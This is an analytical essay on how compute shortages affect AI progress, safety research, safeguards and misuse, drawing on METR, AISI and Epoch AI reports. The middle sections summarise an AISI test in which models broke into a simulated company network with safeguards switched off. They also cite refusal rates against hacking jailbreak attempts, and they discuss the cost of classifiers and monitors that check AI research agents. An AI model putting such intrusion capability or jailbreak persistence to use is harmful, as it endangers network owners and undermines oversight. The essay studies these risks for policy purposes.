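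METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

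*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

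Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. A shortage of research chips would appear in that analysis. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

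Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or too harsh. "Led" is also a matter of judgement, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact figure.

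### Faster researchers need more chips

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to do so by more than a factor of two to double the total. They would need to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
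2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from chips for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important, progress grows with the square root of the work done. A speed-up of two to three therefore requires four to nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for months takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

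Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks this reasoning leaves out the chips. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he uses a similar model, with slightly more weight on work than on compute:

research progress = work^0.55 × research compute^0.45

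If AI lets researchers do four times as much work, progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. If the company also gives them four times as many chips, progress rises by a factor of four, so a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased its researchers' chips in proportion to their speedup, AI would account for only 55 percent of the combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI. This assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute as fast as its researchers sped up, which is doubtful in a shortage. If it couldn't, AI's share would be higher.

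By the same formula, when four times as much work is being done, each research chip contributes 2.1 times as much progress as before, so customers would have to pay about twice as much to remain an equally good use of a chip. As in-house models get better at research, serving customers means giving up more progress, and a company that cares mainly about progress would move chips from customers to research.

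But a general shortage also slows research. If a company had only half the research chips it wanted, progress would fall to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of what it would have been. The risk of concentration is greatest when a company is short of chips for customers but protects its research. Anthropic's research share in the spring fits this pattern, though Anthropic may have cut research too.

Money limits how many chips a company can take away from its customers. Compute already costs Anthropic more than half its revenue, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, quotes a remark that paying for it all "requires revenue from end customers". A company that left its customers with too few chips would soon have trouble renting more. Google and Meta have more freedom because they can pay for research from advertising.

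### Scarcity or strategy

A company might keep its best model in-house even with plenty of chips. It could want a head start on competitors or fear that they would distil the model. It could also consider the model dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos. To show that scarcity is the cause, we would need evidence that the company behaves differently when it has more chips.

| What to observe | If scarcity is the cause | If strategy is the cause |
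|---|---|---|
| How the company divides a large new supply of chips | Customers' share rises | Research keeps its share or gains |
| Whether customers can buy the in-house model at a high price | Yes, by the token | No, at any price |
| The wait between first use by staff and public release | Longer when chip rents are high | Unrelated to chip rents |
| Limits on the staff's own use | Staff face limits too | Staff have all they can use |

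The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic raised its customers' limits on the day it announced the SpaceX deal, which suggests a compute shortage had kept them low. But it didn't sell Mythos Preview to the general public at any price, which suggests caution or strategy. Figures on how Anthropic divided its compute between research and customers before and after the deal would help settle the question.

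*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, including the hours used, the type of work, the user and the model, and publish the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could disguise research as something else, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

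They are meant to let governments verify a slowdown in AI research. In their invented example, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. Such a slowdown would make existing models easier to get. A shortage that companies pass on mainly to their customers does the reverse. It limits the use of models that outsiders have tested, while protecting the development of models they haven't seen.

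### OpenAI's 20 percent

Safety research also needs chips, and it brings in little revenue by itself. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs and never gave it close to 20 percent.

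OpenAI was short of chips in those months, when it also paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus. But the compute it had promised the team soon became a small share of its total. The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company had about 0.2 gigawatts that year. A fifth of that is 40 megawatts, or 2 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had by 2025. (The promise would be larger if "secured" included chips on order.) OpenAI could have delayed the team's chips for a year and then delivered them in full with little effect on its other work. It dissolved the team instead, which suggests that priorities mattered more than scarcity.

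More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research driven by AI used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may not be typical, and the company decides what to count as safety. If Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute and two-thirds of that goes to research, 6 percent of the research part is still about $1.6 billion a year.

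Tadepalli's formula gives an idea of what a company would gain by cutting safety work in a shortage. If Anthropic moved all of its safety compute to other research, that research would have 100 chips for every 94 it has now, and would speed up by:

(100/94)^0.45 = 1.03, or about 3 percent

Doubling the safety share to 12 percent would slow the other research by about 3 percent. Both effects are small beside the doubling that METR measured. A chip shortage is therefore a weak reason to neglect safety research, although a safety team that has to compete for chips every week may still lose them to a team with a launch date. Besides money for chips, safety work needs skilled people and access to the newest models.

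### The running cost of safeguards

Companies pay for safeguards every time somebody uses a model, so scarcity could tempt them to save there. The best published figures concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check prompts and answers for dangerous content according to written rules. In a test that Anthropic published in early 2025, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. A company with no spare chips would have had to turn away almost a fifth of its users' requests to make room for them:

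1 − 1/1.237 = 19 percent

If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, a company needs about two months of growth to make up for that, but it might well hesitate during a shortage.

A newer version that Anthropic described in January 2026 adds only about 1 percent to compute use, or about three days of growth. It saves compute by checking in two stages. The first test needs very little compute because it uses calculations the model already made while answering, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. For example, if the larger classifier adds 24 percent to the compute for an exchange and checks one exchange in 25, it adds about 1 percent on average.

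Some safeguards might save compute. Requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers pass to Claude Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token. If that price reflects the compute used, and if 4 percent of all use went to Opus this way, Anthropic would save about 2 percent of its compute, which is more than the newer classifiers use. The downside would fall on users who asked harmless questions and got a weaker answer.

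Anthropic has enough compute to run similar checks on the AI agents that do its own research. If those agents use 12 percent of its research compute, a monitor with the same overhead as the first classifiers would use less than 3 percent of research compute, and one as efficient as the newer version would use about 0.1 percent. Monitoring could take more than this because agents' long records may be harder to check than short conversations, but it would still use little compute compared with the agents themselves.

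## Whether shortages reach the dangerous uses

Monitors and classifiers stop requests that look dangerous. A shortage stops requests from users who pay too little or matter too little to the company, so it may miss the dangerous ones. The argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Scarce compute goes to the users who pay the most or whom the company ranks highest.
2. Some dangerous uses need very little compute for what they are worth to the user.
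3. A shortage therefore cuts casual use before it cuts these dangerous uses.

The shortages since 2023 mostly support the first premise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all restricted subscriptions but kept selling the same models by the token. A criminal would be a low-priority customer for all three, but could still have bought tokens with little more than a credit card. The premise fails when a company doesn't sell a model at all. In August 2025, Altman said OpenAI had models it couldn't offer, and no outsider could get those by paying more.

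### A break-in for $168

The best test of the second premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had planted a weak path in earlier test networks for the models to find. Zero Energy had no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model had to find a way in that the designers hadn't intended.

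OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs of a UK cyber test. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra, launched about 11 weeks earlier, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

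A real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. If defenders caught nine attackers out of ten, each successful break-in would cost $1,680. A criminal also has other expenses, such as collecting and laundering the ransom.

Even so, attacks like this would use so little of the world's compute that no plausible shortage would leave too few chips for them. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. At $168 per run, one run against each victim would cost about $475,000. Anthropic spent that much on compute every six or seven minutes in the same quarter.

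Parts of an attack can be far cheaper. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.5 wrote a tool for decoding a compiled program, which is a step towards finding the program's flaws. This took under 11 minutes and cost $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

For the public versions of these models, safeguards are a much bigger obstacle than price. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, according to *path to astra*. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one answer from Astra, compared with two or three from Sol. The extra tries cost very little, but they give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker, and it applies stricter limits to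 accounts it considers risky.

### How far prices would have to rise

An attacker who cares only about money gives up when an attempt costs more than it brings in on average. Token prices can rise by this factor before that happens:

highest price factor = (expected gain − other costs) / token cost per attempt

The expected gain is the chance of getting in multiplied by the average income per break-in, including break-ins where the victim refuses to pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid in a 2021 campaign by the CL0P gang, which probably earned tens of millions of dollars from more than 100 organisations. If the gang earned $20 million from 100 victims, the average was $200,000 per victim.

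The table uses that average income and a much lower one. It assumes $168 in tokens and $500 in other costs per attempt. The $500, the lower income and the success rates below 100 percent are invented.

| Income per break-in | Attempts that succeed | Expected gain per attempt | Price factor that deters the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 | 3 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | 9 |
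| $200,000 | 1 in 10 | $20,000 | 116 |
| $200,000 | All, as in AISI's test | $200,000 | About 1,190 |

A severe shortage could conceivably triple prices, which would deter the attacker in the first row, but a 116-fold rise is hard to imagine. The rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 48 percent in the three months to late November 2026, and it would have to keep rising at that pace for three years to increase 116-fold. Better models also offset higher prices. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost of the break-in by 61 percent, so token prices would have had to rise about 2.6-fold in 11 weeks to keep the cost the same.

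Attackers may be earning less, which would make them more sensitive to the price of AI. Coveware thinks mass data theft like CL0P's is becoming less effective for extortion, and Pogorelec reports that fewer victims are paying. Gangs that earn less per victim have a reason to attack more victims, which makes the cost of tokens matter more. Hacking therefore depends partly on volume, so a shortage might prevent some of the least profitable attacks without affecting the worst ones.

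Some criminals don't need a capable model. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that several gangs were phoning senior partners at American law firms and tricking them into handing over data, without sophisticated hacking. Other criminals may not pay the normal price for tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent AI-assisted attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

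The NCSC had seen that rise since September, and B200 rental prices went up 48 percent in the same months. This is some evidence that higher chip prices don't slow attackers. But Anthropic's token prices fell by about half over the same period, so the shortage may never have affected attackers, and we can't tell how they would have responded to higher token prices.

### Harms that grow with volume

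The argument fails for harms that grow with the amount of AI in use. A single break-in can shut down a hospital, but mass unemployment would require AI to do the work of many people. If a shortage halves the amount of AI that can run, it roughly halves this kind of harm for as long as it lasts. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, a shortage of that size would delay the harm by about seven months.

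Job displacement is probably the best example. After a trial that used over 20 billion tokens, Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, describes OpenAI's model as a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. An hour of the model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, but suppose that it were. Replacing all of the world's 30 million software engineers for 2,000 hours a year would then cost:

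30 million × 2,000 hours × $6 = $360 billion a year

That is about nine times what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026. Price matters much more for replacing engineers than for hacking. If token prices rose tenfold, the break-in would cost $1,680, which a gang could easily afford, but the AI engineer would cost up to $60 an hour, more than many of the world's software engineers earn. A shortage would protect the lowest-paid engineers most, because companies would use the scarce models to replace the most expensive work.

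A shortage also limits how many agents can act at once, which matters if the danger is that they overwhelm institutions or interact in ways nobody foresaw. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could together generate 500 million tokens a second in long agent sessions, enough for about 14 million agents at 35 tokens a second each. At $6 an hour each, a million agents would cost about a third more than Anthropic spends on all its compute. AI research inside the companies is an exception because, although it needs a lot of compute, a developer can put it ahead of its customers.

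Mass persuasion by text takes little computing power. Suppose a government wanted to send ten tailored replies to each of 100 million people, with 8,000 tokens of background and 1,000 tokens of text per reply. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 writes about 400 such replies a second, so it could write all one billion in 29 days. At autumn rental prices, that would cost about $550,000. Getting people to read the replies would be much harder than writing them. But if each reply were a short video that took 1 kilowatt-hour to make, the campaign would need 1 terawatt-hour of electricity, or 114 megawatts for a year. A shortage could delay a campaign of that size considerably.

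Shortages can either reduce or increase the risks of using AI in critical services such as hospitals and power grids. High prices and unreliable access give a hospital a reason to keep its staff trained to work without AI, which slows its dependence. But once the hospital depends on a model, a shortage can cause a dangerous failure by cutting off access. Anthropic's outage in January 2026 lasted about 86 minutes, which would be a long time for an emergency department. Priority contracts would protect the hospital but leave less capacity for customers without them.

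Advice on making a biological weapon would take little compute, because it would require conversations rather than millions of agents. At Claude Fable 5.2's token prices, 1,000 questions with the same token counts as the replies above would cost about $104. The laboratory work is probably a much greater obstacle, and a chip shortage doesn't affect it.

| Risk | Compute needed | Cost | Likely effect of a shortage |
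|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a biological weapon | Some conversations | About $104 per 1,000 long questions | Almost none |
| Breaking into one company | One agent for hours | $168 in AISI's test | Deters only the least profitable attacks |
| Mass persuasion by text | One rack for a month | $550,000 for a billion replies | Small |
| Mass persuasion by video | 114 megawatts for a year | $80 million for electricity alone, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | Delay |
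| Many agents acting at once | Grows with the number of agents | Up to $6 million an hour for a million | Delay |
| Displacement of software engineers | Several times Anthropic's total | Up to $360 billion a year | Delay, longest for low-paid work |
| Dependence in critical services | Continuous use | Varies by service | Slower dependence but more failures |

The costs for hacking and for an AI engineer come from actual use of the models. The others are rough calculations from prices and could be several times too high or too low. Errors of that size wouldn't change the ranking much, because the cheapest and most expensive uses differ by a factor of billions.

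### When a smaller model is good enough

People who can't afford the best model can use a smaller one, so the delay depends on how far the smaller one lags behind. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly, so users who lose access to the largest models needn't lose any ability. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026 as GPT-5 had the previous August.

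A nine-month delay is useful if attackers need the best model. AISI's test suggests that they do for the hardest networks, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, however long it tried. A shortage that restricted everyone to the previous generation would have delayed these break-ins. But the shortages so far have left the newest models on sale by the token, so they restrict only people who can't or won't pay.

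Most attacks don't need the best model. Martin reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses behind the recent rise in attacks were new. The agents search exhaustively for old mistakes, such as a forgotten password or key, and are easy to detect for now because they create a lot of conspicuous network activity. A cheap open-weight model can do this searching, so a shortage of frontier compute is already irrelevant to this kind of attack.

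### Whether defenders wait longer

Companies and software maintainers use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so a shortage could worsen security by slowing them down. Higher prices affect these defenders more in one respect, because a security firm has to test every client, while an attacker can stop after the first successful break-in. At AISI's median cost, testing 1,000 clients' networks would take $168,000 in tokens. If prices tripled, the firm would need another $336,000, and an attacker targeting one network would need another $336.

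Defenders of shared software have an advantage that partly makes up for this. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is protected, so one search for flaws can protect millions of computers. Compute was evidently not too scarce for this work in autumn 2026. Linux's developers fixed over a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

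In two known cases, worries about compute or a cap on it affected protective work: the White House held up the expansion of Project Glasswing, and Google limited Meta's use of Gemini. No attacker is known to have given up for lack of compute, but one who did would be unlikely to announce it. The evidence is therefore uneven, though it is consistent with the two sides having different compute needs.

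Other limits probably matter more to defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He doesn't think automated defences are mature enough to rely on. Intruders don't care what breaks, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems that keep patients alive. Safeguards on AI models also get in defenders' way, while attackers can avoid them by using open-weight models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a volunteer maintainer outside Glasswing who asked it about a security flaw could get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

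Maintainers are also short of people to check and repair the flaws that the models find. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing would pay for almost 600,000 runs like AISI's. Even if each run found only one flaw, fixing them all would take about 50 years at the rate Linux's developers were fixing flaws.

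## Forecasts and rules that count compute

A break-in that costs $168 in tokens uses too little compute for a chip shortage to prevent it, and a regulator who counts chips would probably miss it too. Governments still base rules on compute because the other ingredients of AI are even harder to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe four properties that make it attractive to them:

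1. Compute is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
2. It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models.
3. It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count the chips and the operations they perform.
4. Few companies make it. ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips.

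The shortages since 2023 support the fourth point, because a few suppliers of memory and packaging limited world output. Ownership of compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

But the owners of the chips often aren't the users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a register of chips by owner and location would have shown no change. As a remedy, Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report the largest users.

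That would catch a lease like Anthropic's but not a small deployment. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators can't hope to find every copy of a model, because one copy needs few chips and anyone who has the weights can pass them on. They therefore want governments to regulate the development of frontier models as well as their use. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, mainly to protect privacy, but this would also exempt the dangerous uses that need the least compute.

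### Thresholds that stop at training

The best-known rules of this kind set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic. In the United States, an executive order that is no longer in force required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither threshold counts inference.

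A rough calculation shows how much computing this leaves out. By the standard approximations in Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens:

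training: 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

running: 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

The model is slightly above the European threshold. Processing 51 trillion tokens with it takes as much computation as training it did. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, so one company could process 51 trillion in about 26 days. Matching the training computation might take a little longer, because providers save some work by reusing stored results. The model would have the same legal status if nobody used it.

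Developers can also get more ability out of a model at inference by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. That model would be far below both thresholds.

A shortage of serving compute makes this route, which the thresholds don't cover, more expensive. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, it reduced the compute used for each answer without changing the model that a threshold would classify.

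Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would then have many models to examine, and some newer models with the same abilities would fall below the threshold.

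### Rules for running a model

Ansari's alternative is to govern inference directly. The September 2026 paper rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying account holders, filtering answers, limiting usage, suspending customers |
| Possible in two to three years | 2 | Proof from a protected part of the hardware that a particular model ran; logs of which parts of a model each request used |
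| Five to ten years of research needed | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy and cost of each request as a regulatory signal |

"Deployable now" means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology, often for billing or preventing abuse, even if a regulator couldn't rely on it. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

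Usage limits are among the 15. Companies already use them to share out scarce chips, so a government could order a lower limit for a risky model without building anything new. But some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, so a limit strict enough to stop a $168 break-in would also stop their ordinary work. Output filters and identity checks are more promising because they can distinguish between uses.

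Ansari also rates each method against 12 kinds of adversary, which differ in their resources and in whether they develop, host, use or retrain the model. Thirteen of the 20 methods are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against one with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that hosts the model itself, because the state can switch off the counters and filters. The ratings are based on the practices of commercial providers, so they hardly apply to someone who runs Kimi K3 on a private cluster. For such users, Ansari relies instead on controlling the hardware.

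### Longer waits for bigger clusters

Many forecasts of AI progress are also based on compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of lead time, the time between planning a project and using the result.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
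| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. Investors don't know whether a much larger cluster will pay off, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Instead, they fund a smaller step, wait to see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next. Longer lead times delay each decision. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

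Investors could move faster if they learned to predict earnings from test results instead of waiting for a product. Companies can also build data centers faster, as xAI did with Colossus 1. Epoch AI acknowledges that a tenfold increase might add only four months, but it still expects a slowdown.

The leading companies' budgets for 2026 showed no slowdown. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. One reason is that a large developer can grow by taking a bigger share of existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

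Leading labs can't increase their compute faster than the world's total indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

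Epoch AI may therefore be right that a slowdown is coming but expect it too soon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an older report that growth in training compute couldn't last and that the slowdown might already have begun. OpenAI's compute later grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their argument has three steps:

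1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute for experiments.
3. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates until 2025, so the ratio between the two rates should hold in future.

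This gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that milestone would happen after growth slows.

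Whitfill and colleagues also tested part of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

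The second step is the weakest. It assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms, so AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. That assumption is harder to defend given METR's tentative finding that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, even if more research compute explains part of it, as Tadepalli argues. If AI keeps taking over research, the 2033 forecast is therefore probably too late, even if compute growth slows.

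### AI 2027 and a one-year slip

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that automates programming and then AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the scenario's assumptions about chips. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The table compares these assumptions with later estimates, mostly by Epoch AI.

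| | Assumption in April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million sold, if the total grew two- to threefold |
| Leading company | Average of 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026 | OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 |
| Power for all AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
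| Leading company's share for customers, 2026 | 28 percent | Under a third at Anthropic in the first half of the year |

The chips arrived roughly on schedule, despite the shortages. They seem to need about twice as much electricity as Dean expected, though the two power estimates may not cover exactly the same things.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute had grown mostly as the group's AI 2027 scenario predicted, but that measured progress overall was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

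If the supply of chips slipped by a year, the world would have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the number Dean expected for the end of 2026, instead of 100 million. A leading company with 15 percent of the total would have 6 million instead of 15 million. Dean assigned 35 percent of the company's compute to research experiments in late 2027, or about 5.3 million H100-equivalents. Keeping all of those for research would take almost nine-tenths of the company's reduced supply, so it couldn't make up for the shortage just by cutting the compute that serves customers.

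If the company cut everything in proportion, the effect on the forecast would depend on how closely progress follows compute. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, abilities would slip by about a year too. With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon at the end of 2027 would be 3.3 times shorter than expected, so an AI that should have managed a month's work would manage about six working days. Tadepalli's formula, which gives more weight to researchers' work, implies a smaller effect:

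(6/15)^0.45 = 0.66

Research would go at about two-thirds of the planned speed, and a year's progress would take 18 months.

But the company might outbid others and keep its 15 million. The forecast for the leading company would then hardly change, while everyone else would have 25 million instead of 85 million. A forecaster who knew only the world total would miss that the leading company's supply had stayed the same.

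Shortages could last longer in the 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on chipmaking equipment. At that rate, a company with 30 percent too few chips would need 19 months to catch up, compared with three and a half months at 3.4-fold growth.

### Whether a delay ends in a jump

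Opponents of pausing AI often warn of an overhang. Unused chips, better algorithms or unmet demand may accumulate while something holds AI back, so that AI advances or spreads suddenly when the obstacle disappears. Society would then have less time to adjust than if AI had advanced steadily.

When power is the constraint, unused chips can accumulate, as some hardware did in warehouses in autumn 2026. A large number of chips could then start running as soon as the grid connection was ready. Unused chips are rarely a problem after a chip shortage, because nobody has a stockpile.

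Algorithmic progress is a more serious concern, because researchers keep working during a shortage. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms are worth about a 3.5-fold increase in training compute each year. If the supply of chips also grows 3.4-fold, the two together normally bring a 12-fold gain. Suppose a company gets no new chips for a year and then gets the whole year's growth at once. If its algorithms improved at the usual rate in the meantime, the new chips bring a 3.4-fold jump, which puts the company exactly where it would have been without the shortage.

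However, the company also had fewer chips for experiments. If that halved the growth rate of its algorithms, they would improve only 1.9-fold during the year. After the new chips arrived, the total gain would be:

1.9 × 3.4 = about 6.5-fold

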